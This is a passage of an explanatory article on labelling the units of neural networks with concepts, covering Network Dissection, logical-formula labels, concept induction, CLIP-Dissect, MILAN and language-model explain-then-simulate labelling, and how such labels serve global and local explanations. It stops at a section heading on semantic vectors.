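# Labelling the units of a neural network with concepts to explain both whole models and single predictions

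## Units, concepts, and the two kinds of explanation

Labelling the units of a neural network means attaching a word, phrase or sentence to each of the network's internal parts to describe what that part responds to in the input. A deep network may have many thousands of these parts. Its designers choose how the parts connect and which examples to train on, but training sets the numbers that govern them, and nobody assigns meanings to the parts. Some still respond to things a person can name, such as dog faces, printed text or lamps. Researchers look for these correspondences, first in image classifiers and more recently in language models, both to describe what a network has learned in general and to explain why it gave a particular answer to a particular input. Much of the interest in labels comes from the possibility that the same words could serve both purposes.

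### Inside one image classifier

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network that makes a convenient example. Places-CNN sorts photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom, art gallery or bookstore. It learned from 2.4 million labelled photographs, and its first guess is right about half the time. ("CNN" stands for convolutional neural network, a common design for image recognition.)

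The network computes in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. The early layers are convolutional. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes how such a layer works. A filter, which is a small grid of learned weights, slides across the input and computes a weighted sum at every position. Negative sums become zero. A pooling step often follows, which shrinks the result by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The output is a map of numbers that are high wherever the input matched the filter. A filter and its map together make up a convolutional channel. Later layers are fully connected, which means each neuron takes a weighted sum over the entire layer below and outputs a single number. The last layer converts its sums into one probability per scene.

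| Layer of Places-CNN | Units | Numbers per unit |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 55 × 55 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 |
| pool5 | 256 | 6 × 6 |
| fc7 | 4,096 | 1 |
| output | 205 | 1 |

A "unit" is either a channel or a neuron, and its activation is the number, or map of numbers, that it outputs for a particular input. Each of the 36 numbers in a pool5 map depends on one region of the photograph, which in theory is 195 pixels across. Zhou and colleagues measured the region that actually affected the activation by sliding a small patch over the images that activated each unit most strongly, at about 5,000 positions per image, and recording where the activation changed. This region averaged 72 pixels across, which is large enough to contain a lamp but not most of a room.

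A direction is a weighted combination of the units in one layer. Write φ(x) for the list of activations that a layer gives for input x, with one entry per unit. The activation along a direction v is then

v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + vₙφₙ(x).

If the direction v puts a weight of 0.6 on one unit and 0.8 on another, and those units have activations 2 and 1, the activation along v is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so any question about a unit, such as which photographs activate it most, also applies to a direction.

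To find out what a unit responds to, researchers run a large collection of inputs, called the probing dataset, through the network and see which ones activate the unit. Zhou and colleagues used about 200,000 images, roughly half centred on objects and half showing whole scenes. If a unit responds to something that the dataset lacks, this method cannot label it correctly.

### Early findings

Zeiler and Fergus gave one of the first systematic accounts of these responses. They took the nine strongest activations of a channel and ran the network's operations backwards from each to recover the pixel structure behind it. Second-layer channels responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, third-layer ones to textures such as mesh, fourth-layer ones to dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer ones to whole objects in varied poses. The top images for one fifth-layer channel seemed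 to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that it responded to the grass in the background. Zhou and colleagues then showed crowd workers the 60 image segments that most strongly activated each unit, and asked them to name the common theme and mark the segments that did not fit. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than 75% of the segments fitted the theme. In pool5 the workers found 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps of different kinds, although the training labels had named only scenes. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with the number of scene categories for which that object was the best clue (0.84) than with how often the object appeared (0.54). In 2017, Network Dissection replaced the crowd workers with an automatic score.

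The idea of distributed representation gives reason to doubt that single units are the right place to look for concepts. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted it with local representation, which uses one unit per thing. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. They favoured this kind partly because it generalises. If "chimpanzee" and "gorilla" are similar patterns, then learning that chimpanzees like onions changes connections that also serve gorillas, so the new fact carries over. They granted that it seems harder to name a pattern than a unit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, credit Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) with showing that networks can learn such patterns while their neurons still encode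 readable features. In deep networks, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that the images with the highest activation along random directions shared as much visible meaning as the top images for single units. They judged this by looking at rows of pictures, and their conclusion was probably too strong, since *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites later work in which single units matched concepts more closely than random directions did. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, provide separate evidence that most of the code is distributed. They scored each of 256 fifth-layer filters as a detector for 20 kinds of object and found good single-filter detectors for only a few, including bicycles, people, cars and cats.

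### Global and local explanations

A local explanation explains one output on one input, while a global explanation explains what the model has learned and how it behaves in general. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, add a semi-local category for explanations of groups of inputs, such as all images of one category. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) treats these as global techniques applied to a subgroup. The choice of term matters little, but many explanations in practice concern a class rather than a single photograph or an entire model.

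The most familiar local explanation of an image classifier is a heatmap, which colours each part of the input by how much the output depended on it. Zeiler and Fergus made an early version by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top answer became "tennis ball". The map shows that the face region mattered, but not whether the output depended on the fur, the eyes, the outline of the muzzle or some mixture of them, since all of these occupy the same pixels. Someone reading the map has to guess, and tends to choose whatever feature a person would have used.

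A catalogue of labelled units, by contrast, describes the whole model but does not explain why one photograph came out as "bedroom". *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) argues that units reveal how a classifier breaks a scene class down into particular visual concepts. The catalogue for pool5 has 256 entries, however, and many of those units will be active at once. In a network of very similar design, Agrawal and colleagues found that about 28% of the numbers in this layer are non-zero, or some 2,500 of the 9,216. Knowing that one of the active units responds to lamps does not show whether the lamp affected the answer.

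### One vocabulary for both

The proposal is to use the same unit labels in both kinds of explanation. If a unit responds to beds in every photograph, "bed" can be used with the same meaning to describe how the model recognises bedrooms and to explain its prediction for one photograph. The explanation of a single prediction then draws on evidence from the whole probing dataset, and anyone who doubts it can check the label against other images.

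The arithmetic is simplest at the last hidden layer, fc7. The score for a scene, before conversion to a probability, is a weighted sum of that layer's activations plus a constant:

score(bedroom, x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + b.

The weights are the same for every photograph, so they belong to a global explanation, while the products wᵢφᵢ(x) vary between photographs and belong to a local one. For example, suppose a "bed" unit has a weight of 0.8 towards bedroom and a "window" unit has a weight of 0.2. If their activations in a photograph are 3 and 5, the bed unit contributes 2.4 and the window unit contributes 1.0, so the bed unit contributes more to the answer even though the window unit is more active. In a photograph with no bed in view, the bed unit would contribute nothing, but its weight, and so its place in the global explanation, would stay the same.

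In real networks, the layer with the easiest arithmetic has some of the units that are hardest to name. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that units in the fully connected hidden layers tend to respond to a mixture of different concepts, a property later called "polysemanticity"; one visualisation showed a yellow dog merged with a bathtub. Units in pool5 are easier to name, but two more layers with their own zeroing steps lie between them and the output, so no fixed weight connects a pool5 lamp unit to "bedroom". Methods such as Concept Relevance Propagation instead estimate the unit's contribution separately for each photograph.

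Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, explained both whole models and single predictions using directions instead of single units. They computed one direction for each of 1,000 object classes. They compared these directions with each other to describe the model, asking for example how important "stripe" is to "zebra", and used the same directions to produce sharper heatmaps for individual decisions. Canizales (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, also addresses both levels. It looks for the smallest sets of concepts that cause an outcome on single images, then aggregates them over collections of images on which the model shows a common behaviour.

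### Three conditions

For a label to help explain both a whole model and a single prediction, it has to hold across inputs (stability), the unit has to affect outputs in the way the label suggests (effect), and the labelled units together have to account for most of what drives the prediction (coverage). Barez and colleagues describe a neuron that would meet the first two conditions. Its activation is large whenever the word "blue" occurs and close to zero otherwise, and when an experimenter changes the neuron, the model's output shifts towards or away from blue-related concepts.

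Stability is easy to overestimate, because most labels start from the inputs that activate a unit most. Agrawal and colleagues point out that if the ten images that most activate a filter all show cats, we still don't know how the filter responds to other cats. A true cat detector needs both high precision (nearly everything that activates it is a cat) and high recall (nearly every cat activates it). The 75% threshold that Zhou and colleagues used applies to precision on the top 60 segments. It doesn't measure recall or cover the moderate activations that make up most of a unit's behaviour. Local explanations usually concern ordinary photographs, which may well activate the unit only moderately, so labels most need checking in that range.

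A label can correctly describe a unit's inputs but mislead about its effect. In a photograph of a car, Zeiler and Fergus found that the strongest fifth-layer channel responded to the text on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. An explanation based on the most active unit would have named the text. Gu and Tresp tested units' effects on 50,000 images. For each image, they took the unit most often active for the correct class and raised it to 1.5 times the largest activation in the layer. This increased the probability of that class by about one in a million on average, while multiplying the whole layer by a mask derived from the class's direction increased it by 0.19. Only intervening on a unit itself directly tests its effect. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) divide methods for explaining single neurons into those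 that compare a unit's activations with a concept and those that intervene on the input or the unit and measure what changes.

Coverage is a property of the whole set of labels. In pool5 of Places-CNN, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues thought this might reflect incomplete learning, or a second representation built from textures and parts. Counting labelled units is a poor measure of coverage because a few units could account for most of a decision. A better measure for a single prediction is the labelled units' share of the total contribution, with every contribution counted by its absolute size. In the invented bedroom example above, "bed" and "window" contribute 3.4 in total. If the unlabelled units contribute another 6.6, coverage is 34%, so an explanation that mentions only a bed and a window is accurate but leaves out about two thirds of the total contribution.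 Results from Agrawal and colleagues suggest that short lists of units will often have low coverage. For most kinds of object, a classifier needed around 30 to 40 filters to reach 90% of the performance it had with all 256. Barez and colleagues make a related complaint about explanations of internal mechanisms in general, that it is hard to tell whether the computation someone has found is sufficient or is one of several working together.

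Coverage also trades off against stability. Loosening the test for labels lets more units have one, but the added labels fit some photographs and not others.

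## How a unit gets its label

A labelling method takes a unit's recorded activations on a probing dataset and looks for the description that best fits them. Methods differ in where the candidate descriptions come from and how they measure the fit. Early methods choose from a fixed list of concepts that people have marked in images. Later ones take the words from another trained model, so labelling takes much less work, but the source of a wrong label is harder to trace.

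### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned the search for a label into a comparison of areas. Their method needs images in which the pixels already have concept labels. The team merged five existing collections into a dataset called Broden, with 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels at once, so a pixel on a black cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The procedure for one unit is:

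1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold T that only 0.5% of all the numbers in those maps exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and interpolate between neighbouring numbers. Halfway between a 2 and a 6, for example, the enlarged map has a 4.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T. These pixels are the unit's mask, M.
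5. For each concept c, compare M with the pixels L that have that label, and compute the intersection over union (IoU) across the dataset:

IoU(c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

6. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, as long as that IoU is above 0.04.

The sums run over images x, and the bars mean "number of pixels in". IoU ranges from 0, when the mask and the concept never overlap, to 1, when they coincide exactly.

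Suppose the dataset has 10 million pixels, so the mask covers 50,000 of them. Lamps cover 80,000 pixels, of which 20,000 are in the mask. Together the two areas cover 50,000 + 80,000 − 20,000 = 110,000 pixels, so the IoU for "lamp" is 20,000 / 110,000, or 0.18. Yellow covers a million pixels, of which 40,000 are in the mask, so its IoU is 40,000 / 1,010,000, or just under 0.04. The unit gets the label "lamp", even though twice as much of its mask is yellow, because IoU is also lower when more of a concept's pixels lie outside the mask.

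A cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks, because IoU can't exceed the smaller of the two areas divided by the larger. A mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels can score at most 0.1 against a concept that covers 5% of them. A unit with a low IoU can also be a fairly good detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a unit with an IoU of 0.09 for "airplane" distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy on a different dataset.

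The label depends on the threshold. If the example used the top 4% of activations, the mask would grow to 400,000 pixels. It might then include 60,000 lamp pixels and 250,000 yellow ones. "Lamp" would have an IoU of 0.14 and "yellow" 0.22, so the label would change. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found this effect in real units in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same method. At the strict threshold, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at a looser threshold the best label for both was "brown". They prefer the strict threshold because it reveals the more specific concept. That is reasonable for a catalogue of what a network can detect, but "brown" may better describe how these units behave on an ordinary photograph.

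*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* studied VGG-16, a deeper scene classifier. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 93 distinct concepts (51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours). Some concepts, such as "airplane" and "head", matched more than one unit. This version of the method used a threshold of 1%. It also replaced the hand annotations with a segmentation model, a network that predicts which pixels show which concept, and this extended the vocabulary to 1,825 concepts.

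Bau and colleagues had crowd workers check their labels for units in AlexNet, the design behind Places-CNN. They kept only the units for which people had agreed on a description, which left 194 of the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer. Raters then saw 15 highly activating image patches per unit and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the fifth layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, compared with 82% of the human ones, because Broden has too few words for simple visual patterns.

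The same score let the team test whether single units are special at all. Szegedy and colleagues had found that random directions in a layer looked as meaningful as single units. If that is right, rotating the layer should not reduce the number of concepts it matches. A rotation replaces the 256 units with 256 new directions at right angles to each other, and it loses no information. Write f(x) for the layer's output, g for the rest of the network and Q for the rotation. If the rest of the network first undoes the rotation, every prediction stays the same:

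g(Qᵀ Q f(x)) = g(f(x)).

When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the fifth layer, its units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. In the longer paper, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other networks, and the number of matched concepts fell in both. They also retrained the layers above, with and without the rotation, and reached nearly the same accuracy (51.7% and 51.9%). Training therefore lines up many concepts with individual units, even though the network can classify about as well without this.

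The longer paper also suggests why Szegedy and colleagues came to a different conclusion. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated direction looked very consistent, but the direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best unit's. The top images alone can't show this difference. But the experiment does not show that units are the best directions, because it compared them with randomly rotated directions rather than searching for good ones.

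Zhou and colleagues list several ways the method can miss a meaningful unit. Broden may lack the concept, as it lacks "the corner of a room". The unit may be more specific than any Broden label. For example, a unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would have a low IoU with "chair". A group of units may represent a concept together without any one of them matching it. The enlarged maps can also be a few pixels out of place.

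### Formulas and background knowledge

Combining the concepts in a fixed list gives more possible labels. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) label units with logical formulas built from concepts with AND, OR and NOT. A formula has a mask, just as a single concept does, so the same IoU score applies. For example, the mask of "water AND NOT blue" contains the water pixels that are not blue.

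There are far too many formulas to try them all. In the setting that Mu and Andreas studied, an exhaustive search would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, according to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025). Mu and Andreas used a beam search. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best, then extends each of those with every other concept and again keeps the ten best, repeating this up to a chosen formula length. The search can miss the best formula if that formula's first few terms score badly by themselves. The 2025 paper seeks to remove this weakness with a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula.

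A formula can match a unit more closely than a single concept can. For one unit in a scene classifier, the best single-concept label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-term formula raised the IoU to 0.17. It included bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and similar places, and excluded football fields and railings. The unit detects sports grounds in general, but the annotations had no word for them. Across the layer's 512 units, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten terms.

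Part of that gain is automatic. A search that allows long formulas still includes the short ones, so the best possible score can rise but never fall, even for a unit with no coherent meaning. A higher score alone therefore doesn't show that the longer labels are better explanations. Mu and Andreas also read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% of the units had learned some meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Among the meaningful units, 28 had formulas whose words seemed unrelated although the pictures had something in common. The unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", for example, detected vertical rails. Someone still has to look at the images to find what such a unit detects.

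Formulas also work for text, where a concept is a yes-or-no property of the input instead of an area. Mu and Andreas examined a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Their concepts included "the word 'man' occurs in the first sentence". One neuron's formula made a crude shortcut easy to see. The neuron was active mainly when "man" occurred in the first sentence but not in the second, and it pushed the network towards "contradiction".

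Concept induction also makes better use of the annotations by adding knowledge about how concepts relate. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, drew labels from a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia. Their follow-up, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), describes the three inputs: images that activate the unit, images that do not, and the hierarchy. Annotated objects link each image to the hierarchy, so an image with an annotated door becomes an example of the class "door". A reasoning program then searches for a class that includes the activating images and excludes the others.

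Suppose three images activate a unit, and their annotations list a sofa and a lamp, an armchair and a rug, and a park bench and a tree. Two other images don't activate it, and their annotations list a lamp and a desk, and a tree and a road. No listed object appears in all three activating images, but the hierarchy classes sofas, armchairs and benches as seats, and neither of the other images has a seat listed. The unit can therefore get the label "seat" even though no annotator used the word. Network Dissection could produce this label only if "seat" were in its list of concepts.

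The program's answer is a hypothesis, which researchers then test on new images. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), a label passes if at least 80% of the images that show the concept activate the unit, which is a test of recall. The study also records how often other units activate on the same images, since a label does little to distinguish a unit if its images activate all the others too.

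Concept induction has trouble telling apart objects that occur together, because the annotations list objects without their positions. If nearly every picture of a bed also shows a pillow, then "bed" and "pillow" cover the same activating images. If a pillow unit were labelled "bed", new pictures of beds would still activate it, and the test would confirm the wrong label.

### Labels without annotated pixels

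All of these methods rely on people to mark up images, which is slow and fixes the vocabulary in advance. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removes the need for these annotations by using CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers and a text into another, and training makes the two lists similar when the text fits the image. Their similarity is therefore a rough score for how well any word fits any picture.

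The method takes a set of images and a separate list of words. Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words. It has three steps:

1. For every image i and word j, compute CLIP's score Pᵢⱼ. One column of this table describes how strongly a word applies to each image.
2. Run the images through the network under study and average the unit's activation map over each image. This gives the unit a column of its own, with one number per image.
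3. Choose the word whose column is most similar to the unit's column.

How often units get the right label depends heavily on the measure of similarity. Oikarinen and Weng compared several measures on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, whose correct labels are the names of the 1,000 classes. Cosine similarity, which compares the two columns across all the images, found the right name for only 10% of units on average over four probing datasets. They suspect that it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The best measure was right for 77% of units on average, and for 95% when the probing images came from ImageNet.

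That measure concentrates on the unit's top 100 images and corrects for words that would fit almost any set of images. In simplified form, with B for the unit's top images and t for a word, it is

score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t).

The first term is high when the word fits the top images, according to CLIP. The second lowers the score of words that also fit the top images of many other units, and λ sets the strength of this correction. Suppose that for some unit "animal" has a probability of 0.6 given the top images and 0.3 in general, while "dalmatian" has 0.2 and 0.01. With λ = 1, the value that CLIP-Dissect uses, "animal" scores log(0.6 / 0.3) = 0.7 and "dalmatian" scores log(0.2 / 0.01) = 3.0, so the more specific word scores higher although it is less probable.

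CLIP-Dissect is also fast. It labelled five layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, in under four minutes on one graphics processor, while Network Dissection took more than four hours and the formulas of Mu and Andreas took more than 14 hours. When both methods chose from the Broden vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect labelled 58% of a scene classifier's output units exactly right, compared with 44% for Network Dissection.

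However, output units are an easy case because each is trained to match one named class. For 500 randomly chosen hidden units, Oikarinen and Weng found a good match only 65.5% of the time. Averaging the activation map also discards the activation's position, so the method has difficulty with small or simple patterns and sometimes gives labels that are too high-level. It is also limited by what CLIP recognises, which may exclude specialised images such as those from astronomy.

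CLIP-Dissect can find the right label without any example of the concept. Oikarinen and Weng probed the ImageNet classifier with CIFAR-100, a collection of small images that includes no dogs or birds. The method still gave the right breed to 46 of 118 dog units and the right species to 22 of 59 bird units. It labelled two heron units correctly from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, evidently because CLIP and the classifier rank these pictures' slight resemblance to a heron in the same order. This makes the method less dependent on the probing dataset, but nobody could check such a label by looking at the unit's top images.

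A word may also be too short a description. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a phrase. One of its examples is a unit that responds to patches of grass near animals, but not to grass without animals. MILAN starts from the 15 images that activate a unit most, with the active regions marked, and writes a caption for what the regions have in common. To train it, the researchers showed such image sets for about 20,000 units, from seven vision models, to three people each, and collected 60,000 descriptions. One model learned from these how likely a person is to write a description d for a set of regions E. A second learned how likely the description is for any unit. MILAN proposes 50 likely captions and picks the one that maximises

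log p(d | E) − λ log p(d).

MILAN makes the same trade-off as CLIP-Dissect, but with λ = 0.2. A full correction would penalise common words such as "the" and produce ungrammatical phrases. The lower value also favours general descriptions. With the probabilities from the example above, "animal" scores −0.3 and "dalmatian" −0.7, so the unit is labelled "animal". Oikarinen and Weng noticed that MILAN's labels were often too generic, and this setting may be part of the reason.

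On networks not used in its training, MILAN produced phrases closer to human descriptions than those of earlier methods. They scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection and 0.01 to 0.03 for logical formulas. The comparison with formulas is somewhat unfair because they do not read like anything a person would write. MILAN's mistakes resemble those of an image captioner used on images too different from its training data. It described a unit for yellow and green animals, food and instruments as "noodle dishes", one for sea life as "similar color patterns", and one for crowds as "athletes". It also left cupcakes out of its description of a unit that responded to both cupcakes and dog faces.

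### The explain-then-simulate loop

Language models have no pixels to annotate, and many of their neurons respond to patterns that depend on context. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used one language model to label the neurons of another. They worked at OpenAI and labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, with the much larger GPT-4. The procedure has three steps:

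1. **Explain.** GPT-4 reads text excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation next to each token (a word or piece of a word), and writes a short label.
2. **Simulate.** A second copy of GPT-4 reads the label and some other excerpts, without the true activations. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token as a whole number from 0 to 10.
3. **Score.** The correlation between the predicted and the true activations is the label's score. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron, and a score near 0 means that the label is no help in predicting it.

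The team ran 50,000 excerpts through GPT-2 XL and drew on the top 20 for each neuron, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the team showed GPT-4 five top excerpts of 64 tokens each. If a neuron was active on fewer than 20% of tokens, the prompt listed the non-zero activations separately so that the zeros didn't obscure the pattern.

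A label's score depends heavily on which excerpts the simulator has to predict. EleutherAI, a research group, discusses a neuron that activates on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test text is "don't stop at the bus stop" and the true activations on its six words are 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0. A simulator given the label "the word 'stop'" would predict 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 10, for a correlation of 0.63. A simulator given the label "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" would predict the activations exactly, for a correlation of 1. But if every "stop" in the test text came after "don't", both labels would score 1. Excerpts that strongly activate the neuron are likely to be of this kind, so a label that is too broad can get a perfect score on them.

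Random excerpts would show that the label is too broad, but most neurons are active so rarely that a small random sample may not activate them. Bills and colleagues therefore reported two scores, one on five random excerpts and one on a mixture of five top and five random excerpts. Many later papers use the mixture. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used it because it tested each unit on only 640 tokens, and a random sample that small would include strong activations of only the most frequently active units. The mixture makes the score more stable but biases it somewhat towards the strongest activations.

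The labels were mostly poor. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had a label that scored at least 0.8, and most of these neurons were not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht report that the average in one middle layer was 0.147 even on the mixture of excerpts. Scores fell in deeper layers, and fell sharply when the team tried to label the neurons of larger models. Labels improved when GPT-4 thought of counterexamples and revised its first attempt after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Stronger explainer models also wrote better labels, although people still did better than GPT-4. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the best-scoring labels and found that even a high score does not prove that a label is correct.

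A low score has at least three possible causes: the explainer failed to find the pattern, the simulator misapplied a good label, or the neuron has no short description. The loop can't distinguish between these. It also can't show what a neuron does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops would get the same label whether it prepares the model to begin the next word with a capital letter or counts sentences.

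### Labelling systems of 2025 and 2026

In current systems, a language model still reads evidence about a unit and writes a label, as in the first step of the loop. The main changes are to the evidence. Many systems now label the learned features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a much larger set. The labelling procedure is nearly the same for these features as for neurons.

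Several systems now give the explainer information about a unit's effect on the output. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse labelled units, offers a method that gives the explainer 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten output tokens that the unit promotes most. *ADAG* (2026) produces separate descriptions of a neuron's input and output sides. For the input description, it gives a language model excerpts with the activating tokens marked, and a reminder that a neuron's activation can't depend on later words. For the output description, it provides a set of prompts with possible next tokens, each with a number from −10 to 10 for how strongly the neuron suppressed or promoted it. For OpenAI's full-stop neuron, the output description could show whether the neuron promotes capital letters. But this description applies only to the prompts in the set, so it is closer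 to a local explanation than the input description is.

Another change lets the explainer run experiments. MAIA, which Atkinson and Feucht describe as an extension of the OpenAI loop, gives a vision-language model tools for studying image models. It can look up a unit's top images, generate a new image from a text prompt, edit an existing one, and record how the unit responds. If the top images all show dogs on grass, they don't reveal whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass, so MAIA can test it with a picture of a dog indoors and one of an empty lawn. Atkinson and Feucht report a test on artificial units whose correct labels the researchers knew in advance. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to MILAN's, and slightly preferred them to labels from people who had the same tools. Real units may be harder to label, since they may not have a correct label at all.

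Contrast can also come from existing images. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether vision-language models write better labels when the prompt includes contrastive examples as well as activating ones. A model with up to 38 billion parameters proposes candidate labels, and a CLIP-like model then assigns one to the unit. The paper applies the approach to convolutional channels and to sparse autoencoder features. In a case study on images of skin lesions, it replaces the general CLIP model with one specialised in dermatology. This addresses the weakness of CLIP-Dissect on expert images, but it requires a suitable model trained for the field. SemanticLens also relies on CLIP-like models, which it uses to make the units of a whole network searchable.

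Some recent work replaces the simulation step with matching tests, which are easier to run. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses two such tests. In one, a language model receives the evidence for a unit and picks the matching description out of ten, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. In the other, it receives a description and ten excerpts, and picks the five that activated the unit it describes. The other five strongly activated different units, so they are harder to rule out than random text, and a vague label such as "important nouns" would probably fail.

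Most of these systems still write one label per unit, but *NeuronScope* (2026) gives separate labels to the different things that activate a neuron. In newer language models such as Llama-3.1-8B, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms and can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so each neuron has two extremes to describe.

These systems are hard to rank because papers use different units, excerpts, explainers and scoring models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that such pipeline choices account for most of the variation in scores, so a higher score in one paper than in another is weak evidence of a better method. A stronger reason to use output descriptions and experiments is that they can catch mistakes such as a label that fits every top example but names the wrong thing in it.

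### Data, words and strong activations

Even the newest systems require the same three choices as Network Dissection: which inputs to probe the network with, which words are available as labels, and which part of the unit's activity to describe.

| Method | Probing data | Source of the words | Activity behind the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Images with labelled pixels | Fixed list of 1,197 concepts | Top 0.5% of positions |
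| Logical formulas (images) | Images with labelled pixels | Combinations of 1,105 concepts | Top 0.5% of positions |
| Concept induction | Images with lists of objects | About 2 million Wikipedia classes | Activating against non-activating images |
| CLIP-Dissect | Any images | Any list of words | Top 100 images |
| MILAN | Any images | Phrases learned from 60,000 human descriptions | Top 15 images |
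| Explain-then-simulate | Any text | Whatever the explainer can write | Top 5 excerpts |

The accuracy of the labels depends on the probing dataset. CLIP-Dissect's accuracy on the ImageNet output units was 95% when the probing images came from ImageNet and 46% when they came from CIFAR-100, with the same network and list of words. Hidden units have no list of correct labels to check against, so the errors from an unsuitable dataset would be hard to notice. The safest choice is data similar to what the model will receive in use, but that isn't always available, and a modest sample will still miss rare concepts.

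Labels also depend on the list of candidate words. When CLIP-Dissect chose from 3,000 common words, its labels for the same output units had an average similarity of 0.42 to the true class names. This rose to 0.53 with 20,000 words and to 0.97 when the list included the class names themselves. Free-form labels don't need a list, but they are still limited to the descriptions an explainer can produce, and OpenAI points out that some neurons may represent concepts for which people have no word. Free-form labels can also be harder to check. A label from a small vocabulary has a definite meaning that researchers can test against an annotated dataset, whereas it is harder to decide whether a phrase such as "similar color patterns" is true of a new image.

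Reliance on strong activations is the most serious of the three problems for explaining single predictions, which usually involve moderate activations. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, crowdsourced evaluations of labels repeat this bias because they typically show raters only the inputs that activate a unit most. The paper's method chooses more informative inputs and combines noisy ratings more carefully, which together make it about 40 times cheaper to evaluate labels beyond the top inputs.

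*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) addresses this problem at the labelling stage by replacing Network Dissection's single threshold with a lower and an upper one, and finding the best formula for the activations in between. Repeating this for several ranges gives a unit one label for its strongest activations and others for its weaker ones. The catalogue could then include both labels for the horse unit that became "brown" at a looser threshold, and an explanation of a single photograph could use the label that fits how active the unit was.

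## Attaching concepts to directions instead of single units

Labelling usually starts with a unit and looks for a matching concept, but it can also start with a concept and look for the combination of units, or direction, that represents it. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that concepts probably have to share channels, because a layer usually has far fewer channels than the concepts a network would need to interpret a complex scene. A direction found by starting with a concept already has a label, but it may also represent other concepts, and the network's output may not depend on it.

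### Semantic vectors

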